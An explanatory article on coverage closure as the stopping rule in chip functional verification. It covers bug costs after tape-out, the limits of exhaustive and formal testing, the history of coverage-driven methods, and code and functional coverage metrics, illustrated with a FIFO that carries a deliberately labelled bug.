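# Coverage closure as the stopping rule in chip functional verification

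## Why a chip team needs a rule for when to stop testing

Coverage closure is the point at which a chip team has either met each goal it set for how much of the design its tests must exercise or recorded why it left that goal out. Chip companies use it as a main condition for ending functional verification, which is checking that a design meets its specification before it is manufactured. They need a stopping rule because mistakes become very expensive once manufacturing starts, and because no team can test a design completely.

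At this stage, the team checks code that describes a digital chip at register-transfer level (RTL). This code, usually written in a language called SystemVerilog, specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each tick of its clock. Software then translates the RTL into logic gates and arranges them into a physical layout. Checks on those later steps confirm that the gates behave exactly as the RTL does, so any error in the RTL will also be in the gates.

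Checking the RTL, or verification, takes up to 70% of the total effort in a chip project, according to *The EDA Primer*, an introduction to chip-design software (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). *Introduction to Design Verification*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin (McDermott and Warner, 2018), reports that Intel caught 800 logic bugs in the Pentium before manufacture, 2,240 in the Pentium Pro and 7,855 in the Pentium 4. A team near the end of such a project has found thousands of bugs but does not know how many are left.

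### What a bug costs after tape-out

At tape-out, the team sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit, and then processes silicon wafers for three or four months. Before tape-out, an engineer fixes a bug by editing the RTL and rerunning the tests. Afterwards, a fix usually requires new masks and another pass through the factory, which engineers call a respin.

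A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Wong and colleagues, and a respin adds months to the schedule. A Reuters report on Meta's first in-house chip for training AI, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), said that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months, with no guarantee that the chip will work.

For a large manufacturer, the months lost to revising a chip can hurt more than the price of new masks. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* made that judgement about Intel, whose sales volumes are large enough to absorb the price. Intel's Ice Lake processors needed six revisions before they shipped, and its Sapphire Rapids processors had gone through twelve by 2022 and were still not ready for volume shipment. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has since told staff that the first silicon, known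 as A0, must be good enough to sell. Nenni (2026) reports in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* that engineers who need a B0 keep their jobs, and those who need more than that lose them. Only 5% of the chip projects in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported success with first silicon. Meta may have come close with its Iris chip. Paul, Cherney and Nellis, in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, describe a 2026 memo in which Meta reported that six weeks of testing the chip had turned up no major issues.

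McDermott and Warner teach their students a simple model in which finding a bug costs ten times as much in each phase of a project as in the one before. They then spread roughly a thousand bugs over the phases, once for a best-in-class team and once for a team that only breaks even.

| Phase in which the bug turns up | Cost per bug | Bugs, best-in-class team | Bugs, break-even team |
|---|---|---|---|
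| Architecture | $1 | 50 | 50 |
| Specification | $10 | 100 | 100 |
| Logic design | $100 | 200 | 200 |
| Verification | $1,000 | 640 | 440 |
| Joint hardware and software verification | $10,000 | 10 | 150 |
| Test of the manufactured chip | $100,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Return by a customer | $1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total cost | | $961,050 | $16,961,050 |

The round powers of ten are illustrative rather than measured. The two teams do equally well up to the end of logic design, and the whole $16 million difference comes from about 200 bugs that one team catches in verification and the other catches later. Ten of those bugs reach customers and account for $10 million. Engineers use the term "escape" for a bug that verification misses and someone later finds in silicon or in use.

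### Why no team can try every input

If escapes cost so much, a team might hope to rule them out by simulating the design on every possible input. Hsieh, Li and Eslinger, in *Every Cloud*, a paper by engineers at the chip designer Faraday and the toolmaker Mentor Graphics, show what that would take for a trivial circuit, a 32-bit comparator. It receives two numbers, each 32 bits long, and compares them. Each number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so the number of different pairs is

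2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19.

A simulator that tried one pair per nanosecond, a billion every second, would need 1.8 × 10^10 seconds. That is about 585 years.

Adding computers doesn't make exhaustive testing practical for wider inputs. A million machines sharing the work would finish the comparator in about five hours, but if its two inputs were widened to 64 bits, there would be 2^128 pairs to test, and the same machines would need some 10^16 years. One test per nanosecond is also a generous assumption for anything larger than a comparator. Wong and colleagues describe emulators, racks of reprogrammable hardware that imitate a chip, running at 50 million clock cycles a second, which they put at a thousand times the speed of software simulation. Software would therefore simulate about 50,000 cycles a second. At that rate, one second of a 1-gigahertz chip's operation takes more than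 five hours to simulate.

The comparator is also an easy case because it stores nothing, so its output depends only on the two numbers it is currently comparing. Most of a chip does store data, so its response to an input depends on what came before, and a complete test would have to try every input in every state. With n one-bit storage elements, there are up to 2^n states. McDermott and Warner plot 2^n against familiar large numbers, and it passes the number of protons in the universe before n reaches 300. The small processor they set as a class exercise has sixteen 32-bit registers, and those 512 bits alone allow about 10^154 states.

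### What formal verification can settle

Formal verification can cover every input without trying each one. An engineer writes a property, a precise statement of required behaviour, such as that a handshake signal never stays on for more than three cycles. A program then treats the RTL as a mathematical object and looks for any legal sequence of inputs that would break the property. It may return a proof that no such sequence exists, or a counterexample showing one step by step. This works very well for a circuit like the comparator, because the program can reason about the logic without trying all 2^64 input pairs.

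The program may also return neither. As a design grows, so does the number of states the search has to account for, and at some depth it runs out of memory or stops making progress. Hsieh and colleagues ran into this limit when they went back to a bug that had escaped into their own manufactured chip. Their memory controller was supposed to wait at least 11 clock cycles between writing to a bank of memory and issuing a "precharge" command to the same bank, but in the lab the chip sometimes waited only 7. They already knew what the fault looked like, and they had made the search easier by switching off four of the controller's six main input ports and ignoring one of its two outputs. Even so, the first run stalled 22 cycles into the design's operation with no verdict. They then split the search into one run that reached an intermediate state and a second that started from there, which produced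 a counterexample 38 cycles long. The whole exercise then took under an hour, which is impressive for a bug that months of simulation had missed, but they were looking for one known bug in one block.

Besides its limited capacity, formal proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write. Specifications are a poor guide to the awkward ones. McDermott and Warner quote a specification for a DMA engine, a block that copies data without involving the processor. When a transfer ends, the engine must raise an interrupt if interrupts are enabled, or else go idle; and if a certain restart bit is set, it must begin again at once. The specification does not cover the case in which interrupts are enabled and the restart bit is also set. A team could prove that its design satisfies every sentence of that specification and still ship an engine that misbehaves in that case. A team that proves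 properties therefore still has to decide when it has written enough of them.

For these reasons, most projects use formal verification alongside simulation, and seldom in place of it. *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), an essay from Foretellix, which sells verification tools, says that formal methods can do the whole job only in some very limited cases. The methodology of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, calls for both. Wong and colleagues write that engineers usually prove critical properties on selected blocks and rely on simulation for the chip as a whole.

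### One random test, from start to finish

Simulation can reach only a tiny part of what a chip might do, so the team has to choose which part. In the older method, the directed test, an engineer thinks of a situation and writes a test for it, which catches the problems the engineer anticipated. In constrained-random verification, a program draws inputs at random within rules that keep them legal and steer them towards interesting cases. *Hardware Verification In An Open Source Context* gives the example of feeding a processor random 32-bit instruction words.

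The software that does this is called the testbench, and the block or chip it exercises is called the design under test. The testbench includes a generator, which creates the inputs; one or more checkers, which determine whether the design responded correctly; and a coverage collector, which records the situations that have occurred.

A serial receiver from McDermott and Warner's lecture is small enough to follow through a single test. It takes in bits one at a time on a wire, checks them, and writes good data into its buffers. It can handle words of five, six, seven or eight bits, with one or two stop bits to mark the end of a word, and with even parity, odd parity or none. Parity is a simple error check. Under even parity, the sender adds a bit chosen to make the total number of ones even, so an odd count at the receiver means an error occurred in transmission.

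Suppose the generator draws a seven-bit word, even parity, two stop bits and the data 1011001. The testbench also allows deliberate errors, and this time the generator draws a parity error. The word contains four ones, so the correct parity bit is 0. The driver, which converts the generator's choices into signals on the design's input pins, sends a 1 instead.

The simulator runs the receiver's RTL on these signals, cycle by cycle. If the logic is right, the receiver counts five ones, detects the error and writes nothing. A component called the monitor passes the receiver's outputs to the scoreboard, a checker that compares them with expected data. The scoreboard computes from the same random draw that no buffer should change, so if the word appears in one, it reports a mismatch and the test fails. The engineer can replay the failure exactly because all the random draws follow from one starting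 number, the seed.

The coverage collector adds one to its count for "seven bits, even parity, two stop bits". This is one of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and it has now occurred at least once. The collector counts only which combinations the receiver was tested with. The scoreboard checks whether the receiver handled them correctly, and the count would go up even if that check missed errors.

The generator then draws again, and on a large chip it will do so millions of times. The method's main attraction is that these draws include combinations no engineer would have thought to write down. Wong and colleagues put one full run of a complex chip's test collection at thousands of processor-core hours.

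### A generator has no last test

A list of directed tests has a clear end, even if the list is a bad one. An engineer who writes 24 tests for the receiver, one per combination, is finished when they all pass. A random generator can keep producing tests for as long as someone pays for the computers, and a clean run on the thirtieth day looks much like a clean run on the twenty-ninth.

The team also cannot pick a large number of tests and stop there. If the generator draws the receiver's 24 combinations with equal probability, any particular combination still has about a 1.4% chance of never having come up after 100 words. More words reduce that chance, but never to zero, and real designs have situations far rarer than one in 24.

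A falling rate of bug discovery is useful to know about, but a team cannot tell from the bug count alone why the rate is falling. The design may be nearly clean, or the test generator may keep covering the same region while the remaining bugs are elsewhere. A blog post from the toolmaker Cadence describes this kind of saturation, in which a team keeps using computer time to repeat the same process and finds nothing new.

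Extra testing also costs money. In Siemens' *The million-dollar bug*, a verification engineer recalls a vice-president asking about a bug the engineer had found and mentioning that each week of delay was costing the company about $1 million. At that rate, a few months of extra testing cost as much as the masks for a respin.

The textbook *SystemVerilog for Verification* compares a random testbench to a walk through the space of all the design's states, and asks "how do you know if you have reached your destination?" Kantrowitz and Noack, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, had earlier raised the same question in the title of their paper on the Alpha 21164 processor, *I'm Done Simulating; Now What?* Digital tested the processor largely with pseudorandom programs, and they looked for the answer in the coverage record, which showed where testing was incomplete. They assumed that logic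 no test had touched would often contain bugs.

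## How coverage replaced the list of tests as the measure of progress

Before random generation, a chip team could measure its progress by counting tests. The earliest teams hardly needed to. In *A Personal History of Functional Verification* (2016), a Cadence engineer who blogs as tomacadence recalls small chips that eight or ten colleagues checked by studying every gate. Most of those chips went into production from first silicon. Chips soon became too large to review this way. In the second half of the 1980s, according to SemiWiki, companies began employing dedicated verification engineers, who listed a design's features in a spreadsheet or document, wrote a test for each and ticked it off when it passed. According to Electronic Design, a team that had completed 32 of 80 tests was at 40%, and managers generally insisted on 100% before tape-out.

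The spreadsheet could reach 100% even if an engineer had overlooked a feature in the specification or nobody had mentioned that the specification had changed. Careful engineers so wanted a measurement taken from the design itself. At first they borrowed one from factory testing and counted the signals their tests switched both on and off. Once designers wrote chips as RTL, verification engineers could also borrow code coverage from software, where programmers had long counted the lines and branches their tests ran. A line that no test had run often meant that the list lacked a feature. The list remained the main measure, with code coverage as a backup.

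### Random tests broke the link between tests and features

Engineers list each directed test in a spreadsheet beside the feature it checks, so a count of completed tests corresponds to a share of the specification. Random tests break that correspondence because each one may touch a dozen features that nobody chose in advance.

On Digital's Alpha 21164, engineers recorded signals during simulation and tabulated them afterwards to see which cases their tests had exercised. In one table, Kantrowitz and Noack counted how many clock cycles the surrounding system took to acknowledge a command. It took three cycles 189 times and two cycles twice, but never one cycle, which was also legal. The team changed the generator's settings to produce that case. Changes of this kind usually exposed more bugs. The team also had to decide how many combinations of events to require. For traps, the events that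 make a processor break off its program, it aimed for good coverage of each trap alone and of each pair, but did not require every group of three.

Digital's paper appeared at the Design Automation Conference in Las Vegas in June 1996. *Functional Verification Methodology for the PowerPC 604 Microprocessor*, by Monaco, Holloway and Raina, appeared at the same conference and described a team at IBM and Motorola that still used criteria other than coverage to decide when to stop. Its functional conditions for tape-out were a set period without new defects, a target number of simulated clock cycles and a simulated start-up of a simple operating system. Defects fell to zero in the last two weeks while the daily number of cycles held steady.

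The PowerPC team counted events in a few blocks. For one buffer it listed 133 events, and its tests produced 120. Inspection showed that the other 13 were impossible. Monaco and colleagues wanted to do more of this counting because they could not buy computers fast enough to raise the cycle count for each new processor in the family.

### Hollander's e language and Specman

InSpec also launched a commercial tool for the job, Specman, at the 1996 conference. Specman ran programs written in a language called e alongside a simulator. Yoav Hollander, who had worked on verification at Digital's design centre in Israel, developed e in 1992 with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson. Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander* says the name stands for "English minus minus", a play on C++. Hollander founded InSpec, which later became Verisity, in 1995 to sell Specman.

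Engineers had been writing testbenches in C, Pascal, Verilog or any other available language, often as long files of inputs to feed into the design one by one. *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?*, a post by Specman's developers (teamspecman, 2016), describes how the language e changed this work. The engineer writes the rules that legal inputs must obey and lists the situations that tests should produce. A constraint solver then generates random inputs that satisfy all the rules, including those that tie one field to another. The engineer periodically checks how often each listed situation has occurred and adds a constraint to steer the generator towards the missing ones, a loop called coverage-driven verification.

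Functional coverage, the list of situations to observe, restored the link between tests and the specification that random tests had broken. The engineer still went through the specification feature by feature, but wrote down situations instead of the test names used in the old spreadsheet. Any random run in which a situation occurred could tick it off. *Combined coverage methodology speeds verification* (Rosenberg, 2003) called the result "an executable form of your test plan".

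Functional coverage also measured things that code coverage could not. Rosenberg's examples include whether an interrupt arrived while a state machine was in each of its states, and whether the testbench sent two faulty packets in a row. Tests can run every line of the RTL without either happening. Rosenberg worked for Verisity and had a product to sell, but concedes in the article that no test plan can cover every bug. Functional coverage also has the same weakness as the old spreadsheet, because a situation that nobody lists cannot lower the percentage.

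### What coverage found on Intel's Banias

Gluska's *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias*, presented at the 2003 Design Automation Conference, gives an unusually frank account of the method's use on a large commercial design. Banias was Intel's 80-million-transistor processor for mobile computers. At the time, published accounts of chip projects rarely mentioned functional coverage.

The Banias team built its main testbenches in Specman but rejected the pure form of coverage-driven verification, in which engineers write the coverage list first and use it to guide the work. Early RTL changed too often for that, and the engineers did not yet know the design well enough to write a good list. They first used random tests to find as many bugs as they could. When the rate of discovery dropped, around the middle of the verification period, they turned to coverage and eventually monitored 1.3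 million conditions. The coverage work took about 12% of the verification staff effort.

After tape-out, Gluska sorted the 360 RTL bugs that Intel had found in the final six months.

| How the bug related to coverage | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Found by analysing coverage holes | 19 |
| In a function outside the coverage list | 160 |
| Found before the function was clean enough to measure | 56 |
| In a listed function, but in a case the list overlooked | 37 |
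| Found after improvements to the testbench or its checkers | 36 |
| Introduced by late changes and fixes | 32 |
| In a coverage hole that nobody had analysed | 7 |
| Other | 13 |

The team found fewer bugs than it had expected, and 17 of the 19 were in Steer-Decode, the most complex unit. Verification of that unit was running late, so the engineers had cut its coverage list down to the risky features. Elsewhere they measured functions that random tests had already exercised thoroughly, often with lists too large to be useful. One list, for consecutive transactions on the bus, had several million entries. Its holes didn't indicate a clear problem, and the team replaced it with several smaller lists. Still, Gluska judged that at least 10 of the 19 bugs would probably have escaped without coverage.

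The second and fourth rows of the table are a bigger problem for using coverage as a stopping rule. Together they account for 197 bugs, or 55% of the total, in functions or cases that the coverage list left out, so raising the coverage percentage would not have led the team to them. Many of these bugs were in power saving and other features that Intel had put off verifying until late in the project.

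Gluska nevertheless regarded coverage as "an important criterion for tape-out", provided that the team did not rely on the raw percentage. A figure of 80% might be fine or unacceptable, depending on which fifth was missing. Intel therefore graded each set of conditions against its own targets and combined the grades by importance. If G₁, G₂ and so on are the grades and W₁, W₂ and so on are their weights, the grade for a larger part of the chip is

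G = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …).

If one unit scores 90 with a weight of 1, and a riskier unit scores 60 with a weight of 3, the combined grade is 67.5, where a plain average would give 75. The team tracked such grades every week, along with the number and severity of new bugs.

Intel found very few logic bugs in the manufactured Banias processor, and Gluska credits the coverage-based approach. However, the project had no comparison group, and random testing found most of the bugs before anyone looked at coverage.

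### SystemVerilog, UVM and UCIS

In 2003 a team that wanted Specman's methods had to adopt a separate language, e, and critics complained that only one vendor supported it. The SystemVerilog standard of 2005 removed much of that obstacle by extending Verilog, which many designers already used for RTL. EE Times' *Coverage is the heart of verification* (2005) points out that SystemVerilog had explicit constructs for functional coverage, which Verilog and its rival VHDL lacked. Engineers could now write the design, its assertions and its coverage list in one language. Cadence bought Verisity and also had e standardised, and some teams still prefer it.

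A language doesn't specify how to organise a testbench, and toolmakers promoted competing libraries for doing so. The Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), which the standards body Accellera released in 2011, unified them. It gives drivers, monitors and scoreboards a common structure, so engineers can reuse a component from one testbench in another. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at the toolmaker Mentor, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Complete?* that teams can now plug in bought components fairly easily, which used to be extremely difficult. A component for testing a standard bus can come with a coverage list, so the team no longer has to write that part.

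Accellera's Unified Coverage Interoperability Standard (UCIS) followed in 2012 to let tools from different companies exchange coverage results. Ranjan, Weber and Hanna wanted to use it to combine simulation coverage with results from formal tools like those their company, Jasper, sold (*On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure*). UCIS has had less effect than the other two standards. Moyer's *Formal and Simulation Covered Together* quotes a specialist at the toolmaker OneSpin who said that UCIS allowed some kinds of exchange but that its working group had become inactive.

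Merging coverage results into one figure nevertheless became common. Electronic Design describes tools that combine code, functional, assertion and formal coverage into a single percentage, using weights the user selects. Two teams with identical results can therefore report different totals.

### What teams say they stop on

Teams can use coverage without making it their criterion for stopping. In December 2009 Mentor, which Siemens later bought, published survey results in which 48% of the industry used code coverage, about 40% used functional coverage and 41% used constrained-random tests. *Spec + RTL + Coverage = Success*, by Jim O'Connor, reports that in the 2012 edition of the survey, which Wilson Research Group ran with Mentor, only 25% of teams used functional coverage as a sign-off criterion. O'Connor ran a company that sold coverage software and thought the figure far too low.

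Later editions put code and functional coverage into one answer, so their results do not compare directly with that 25%. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, lists the choices that the surveys from 2014 to 2020 offered. Respondents could pick more than one:

- all tests in the verification plan are complete and pass
- code or functional coverage has reached its target
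- an emulated or prototyped version works in the lab
- the rate of new bugs has dropped below a goal
- nobody can think of any more tests to write
- the schedule says sign-off, assuming verification is in order
- the plan says sign-off, regardless of status

In Semiconductor Engineering, Foster wrote that teams increasingly relied on coverage to decide when verification was finished, though teams designing FPGAs, chips that users can reprogram after manufacture, were shifting more slowly. The scale on the 2020 chart for conventional chips ends at 50%, which suggests that no single answer had a majority. Some teams still stopped when they had completed their list of tests or when the schedule required it.

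The 2020 survey also compared FPGA projects in which serious bugs reached production with those in which none did. Among projects without such bugs, 62% used code coverage and 54% used functional coverage, compared with 52% and 47% of projects with them. The gaps are modest, and disciplined teams may simply be more likely both to use coverage and to catch serious bugs.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes two decades in which coverage-driven methods spread and first-silicon success stayed within a fairly stable range. Success then fell from 14.4% of projects in 2024 to the 5% Siemens reported in 2026. The two surveys recruited participants in the same way, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), so a change in survey method is unlikely to explain the drop. Siemens EDA points to failures that arise when hardware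 and software interact in ways no block-level test exercised, and does not blame coverage.

### Closure as a judgement

Practitioners warned early that reaching a coverage target would not prove a design correct. Anderson, in *Achieving Functional Verification Closure*, contrasts functional verification with timing, where a tool can calculate definitively whether signals will arrive soon enough. In functional verification, "the decision to tape out is always a judgment call". In Anderson's account, engineers base that decision on coverage, how often bugs still appear, how complex those bugs are, and experience. People who made their living from coverage tended to agree. The 2005 article in EE Times, by a marketing director at the toolmaker Synopsys, cautioned that high code coverage did not mean a design was free of bugs. Hampton (2008) wrote that the industry had widely adopted coverage-driven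 verification and just as widely accepted that it was an incomplete measurement.

The rule that emerged, as Pete Hardee of Cadence described it to Semiconductor Engineering, is that verification can stop when no checker is failing and coverage has reached a defined level. Hardee added that a team can only have some degree of confidence that both conditions hold, and that the degree it needs depends on what the chip is for. In the same article, Sean Safarpour of Synopsys described teams that had signed off blocks using formal verification alone, although their checks missed about 30% of faults. They knew the blocks from years of earlier use, and closing the gap would have taken another four months.

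## Deciding what to cover: code, functional and assertion coverage

A team that stops verification at a defined coverage level must first decide what to count. Code coverage counts items that a simulator can take directly from the RTL, while functional coverage counts items that engineers write from the specification. Engineers also write assertions, which state behaviour the design must always show, and assertion coverage records which of them the tests exercise. All three measures can reach 100% while the design still has a serious bug.

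The buffer is a FIFO (first in, first out), which stores words and returns them in the order they arrived. Designers put FIFOs between blocks that work at different speeds. This one holds 16 eight-bit words. On every clock cycle, the surrounding logic can request a write, a read, both or neither. The FIFO ignores a read when it is empty, and ignores a write when it is full unless a read in the same cycle frees a slot. A reset can occur at any time and empties the FIFO.

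```systemverilog
logic [7:0] mem [0:15];          // 16 slots
logic [4:0] wp, rp;              // slot number (4 bits) plus a lap bit
wire  [4:0] count = wp - rp;     // words stored, 0 to 16
wire full  = (count == 16);
wire empty = (count == 0);

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) begin
    wp <= 0;
    rp <= 0;
  end else begin
    if (wr && !full) begin
      mem[wp[3:0]] <= din;
      wp <= wp + 1;
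    end
    if (wr && rd && full) begin
      mem[wp[3:0]] <= din;
      wp[3:0] <= wp[3:0] + 1;    // the bug
    end
    if (rd && !empty)
      rp <= rp + 1;
  end
```

The write pointer `wp` holds the number of the next slot to fill, and the read pointer `rp` holds the number of the next slot to empty. After slot 15, a pointer wraps back to slot 0. When both pointers are at the same slot, the FIFO could be empty or full, so the designer has given each pointer a fifth bit that flips each time the pointer wraps. If the slots match, the FIFO is empty when the fifth bits also match and full when they differ.

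The marked line adds one to the slot number but leaves out the lap bit, which makes no difference for slots 0 to 14. At slot 15, the write pointer returns to slot 0 without flipping its lap bit, while the read pointer flips its own correctly. The two pointers now match in every bit, so a FIFO holding 16 words reports that it is empty, and all 16 are lost. This happens only when the write pointer wraps during a simultaneous read and write at full.

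### What the code metrics count

Simulators measure code coverage by adding counters to the design. Antmicro's *Enhancing coverage reporting in Verilator* (2025) describes how Verilator, an open-source simulator, does this. A separate counter for every line would slow the simulation, so lines that always run together share one.

Line coverage is the share of lines that ran at least once. A test that reads and writes but never does both while the FIFO is full runs five of the seven assignments in the block above, or 71%. The two that did not run show the engineer which situation the test left out.

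Branch coverage measures whether each decision has gone both ways. The `if` that handles ordinary writes has no `else`, so a test that requests a write on every cycle and never fills the FIFO would never skip the lines inside it. That test would complete line coverage for the statement but not branch coverage. Verification Academy's *Coverage* also lists path coverage, which requires tests to take every possible route through the code. The FIFO has only six such routes, counting reset, but the number grows quickly with the number of decisions.

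Condition coverage, also called expression coverage, measures which values the inputs to a decision have taken, but its definition varies. For example, a test of `rd && !empty` might run for two cycles, one with a read request to an empty FIFO and one with no request to a FIFO that holds data. *Coverage Part I*, a lecture from the University of Bristol, defines a condition as covered when each input has been both true and false, so this test scores 100%, although no read has taken place. *Coverage Metrics*, in the manual for the open-source coverage tool Covered, counts combinations of input values, so the same test scores 2 out of 4. Verilator has a counter for each set of input values that is enough to determine the result. This expression has three such sets (no request, an empty FIFO, or a request with data waiting), and the test covers two of them, for a score of 67%.

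Toggle coverage measures whether each bit has changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. In Covered's example, a three-bit register takes the values 000, 110 and 010. Its top bit rises and falls, its middle bit only rises and its bottom bit never changes, so the tests cover 3 of the 6 possible changes. A bit that never changes often means that the tests never switched on some mode. But a signal can score 100% without taking every possible value, as a two-bit signal does when it alternates between 00 and 11.

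For memories, Covered also checks whether the tests wrote and read every slot. According to its manual, tests that write too few entries to a memory used in rotation could miss a bug in how the write pointer wraps. The planted bug is similar, but a test can wrap the pointer many times with ordinary writes, satisfy this metric, and still miss it.

Some blocks also have a state machine, logic that moves between a few named states. State-machine coverage counts the states visited and the transitions taken. Covered's example is a state machine that requests a resource and has four states: idle, request, wait and grant. In its test, the grant always arrives one cycle after the request, so the machine never enters the wait state. The test covers 3 of the 4 states and 4 of the 7 transitions. The three missed transitions all enter or leave the wait state.

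Covered's manual recommends 100% for most of these metrics but only 80% or more for combinations of inputs, because some combinations can't occur. Even 100% on every metric wouldn't reveal missing logic, because code coverage measures only the code that exists. If the specification had also required a warning signal when the FIFO holds 14 words, and the designer forgot it, the omission wouldn't show up as an unexecuted line or an untoggled bit.

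Code coverage can also miss errors in logic that is present. In *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi describe a state machine that must leave one of its states within three cycles. Simulation and formal verification both reported 100% code coverage, but the machine could still stay in that state for more than three cycles. In *Query Related to Si bugs*, a post on an engineers' forum, karthik6037 passed on an interviewer's question about why bugs turn up in silicon after code, functional and assertion coverage have all reached 100%. The reply was that code coverage can identify logic that nobody has verified, but cannot establish that anyone has verified the rest, because it has no connection to the requirements.

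### From the specification to bins

To build a functional coverage model, engineers search the specification for the quantities that behaviour depends on. For the FIFO, these are the number of words it holds and the operations the surrounding logic has requested. The engineers then identify the values at which behaviour changes. The FIFO behaves differently at 0 words and at 16, and mistakes tend to cluster one step away from such limits, so 1 and 15 are worth tracking too. The values from 2 to 14 can be grouped together.

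In SystemVerilog, each quantity becomes a coverpoint, and each value or range to count becomes a bin. A cross forms every combination of bins from two or more coverpoints.

```systemverilog
covergroup fifo_cg @(posedge clk iff !rst);
  level: coverpoint count {
    bins none     = {0};
    bins one      = {1};
    bins middle   = {[2:14]};
    bins one_left = {15};
    bins all      = {16};
  }
  operation: coverpoint {wr, rd};    // idle, read, write, both
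  level_x_operation: cross level, operation;
endgroup
```

The simulator samples these values on every clock cycle outside reset and adds one to the count of each matching bin. Five fill levels and four operations give 20 bins in the cross.

The engineer did not have to define the bins for `operation`, because the tool creates them when the code lists none. For `count`, a five-bit number, the tool would have created 32 bins, including 15 for the impossible values from 17 to 31. Automatic bins are a worse problem for wider variables, because Accellera's *SystemVerilog 3.1a* (2004), an early version of the language standard, limits their number to 64 by default. A 32-bit address would get 64 bins of about 67 million addresses each, and a test could cover a bin by using one address in it.

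The 20 bins leave out reset. The design might have a bug that appears only if reset arrives during a write, so the engineer can add a coverpoint for whether reset is on, which doubles the cross to 40 bins.

These bins also leave out history, which SystemVerilog can capture with transition bins. For example, `16 => 15 => 16` counts each time the FIFO goes from full to one short of full and back on successive samples. An engineer worried about how one request affects the next might cross the original 20 bins with the previous operation (four possibilities) and with reset (two), giving 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 bins.

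Eight of those 160 bins can never be hit, because they combine "full now" with "read alone just before", and a cycle with a read and no write always leaves the FIFO below full. If they stay in the total, coverage can never exceed 152 out of 160, or 95%. The engineer can declare them as ignored, which removes them from the total, or as illegal, which also makes the simulator report an error if one occurs. Illegal is the better choice here, since a FIFO that is full right after a lone read has malfunctioned.

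It is easy to ignore the wrong bin. Many FIFOs forbid writes when full, so an engineer used to those might assume that the bin for a read and write at full is impossible here too. Ignoring it would remove the only one of the 20 bins that is close to the bug. *CovVise* (Snyder and Woods-Corwin, 2009) describes a precaution against such mistakes at the computer maker SiCortex. Most teams collect coverage only from passing tests, but SiCortex also recorded which bins its failing tests reached. If a failing test had reached a bin that looked impossible, the engineers investigated before waiving the bin.

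### Reaching 100% with the bug in place

A test of 34 clock cycles can cover all 20 bins of the FIFO's first model. Starting from reset, it tries each operation at each fill level and uses ordinary writes to move up from one level to the next. The table shows how many times each bin occurs.

| Words in the FIFO | Idle | Write | Read | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
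| 2 to 14 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The FIFO gives the right answer every time. The only simultaneous read and write at full happens when the write pointer is at slot 6, where leaving out the lap bit does no harm. The pointer had already wrapped while the FIFO filled from 2 words to 15, but the correct line of code handled that wrap. The test includes both a wrap and a simultaneous read and write at full, but not in the same cycle.

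Code coverage does not reveal the gap. The 34 cycles exercise every line, including the faulty one, all six paths, and every combination of inputs to every `if`. Some upper bits of the pointers have not toggled, and the test hasn't read every slot, but a few dozen more ordinary reads and writes with varied data would cover both without triggering the bug.

The larger models do not guarantee that a test will expose the bug either. None of the 40 or 160 bins depends on the write pointer's position, so a test can fill every reachable bin and still avoid slot 15 at the critical moment. The engineer chose those bins from the specification, which describes a buffer of 16 words and does not need to mention slots or lap bits.

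A long random run would probably hit this bug by luck, because the FIFO is small. If the 16 slots are equally likely, each simultaneous read and write when the FIFO is full has a one-in-16 chance of happening at slot 15. The coverage model would play no part in finding the bug, and the coverage percentage would be the same whether or not the run found it.

### How the percentage is calculated

The simulator first calculates a score C for each coverpoint and each cross:

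C = (bins hit at least N times) ÷ (bins left after exclusions).

The engineer sets the threshold N, which is 1 by default. With N = 5, a bin hit four times counts as zero, but Smith and Aynsley warn in *A Practical Look @ SystemVerilog Coverage* that a simulator's report may show it as 80% covered. A proposed Accellera correction to the standard would exclude a bin from both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage fraction if the engineer ignores every value in it.

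The simulator then combines the scores into a weighted average, as Intel did with its Banias grades. The engineer chooses the weights, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose a test has reached every fill level and every operation, but only 15 of their 20 combinations. The two coverpoints score 100% and the cross scores 75%, so with equal weights the group scores 91.7%. Smith and Aynsley note that a weight of 0 removes an item, and removing the two coverpoints this way lowers the group's score to 75%. If the tool instead counted all the bins together, the group would score 24 out of 29, or 83%.

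Equal weights seem to inflate the score here. With the 2004 standard's default goal of 90%, a report would have marked the group complete with a quarter of the combinations untested. But Snyder and Woods-Corwin point out that counting bins instead would let a cross with 10,000 bins far outweigh ten carefully chosen ones, although it is probably not much more important. They reduced the weight of large tables so that each had about the same influence as a small one.

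Chips usually contain several copies of a block, so the team must also decide whether and how to combine their coverage results. Ellis and Jain, in *Unraveling the Complexities of Functional Coverage*, simulate two copies of a coverpoint with two bins, and each copy hits a different bin. Averaging the copies' scores, the language's default, gives 50%. Merging their results gives 100%, because together they hit both bins. Ellis and Jain generally recommend merging because it leaves less data to store. For two FIFOs, however, a merged score of 100% could hide that one had never been full. Smith and Aynsley suggest keeping separate results when a chip has several copies of a bus interface, so that the team can check that it has exercised each one.

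### Assertions that pass because nothing happened

An assertion is a checker for a single rule. For the FIFO, an engineer could write:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (full && wr && rd) |=> full);
```

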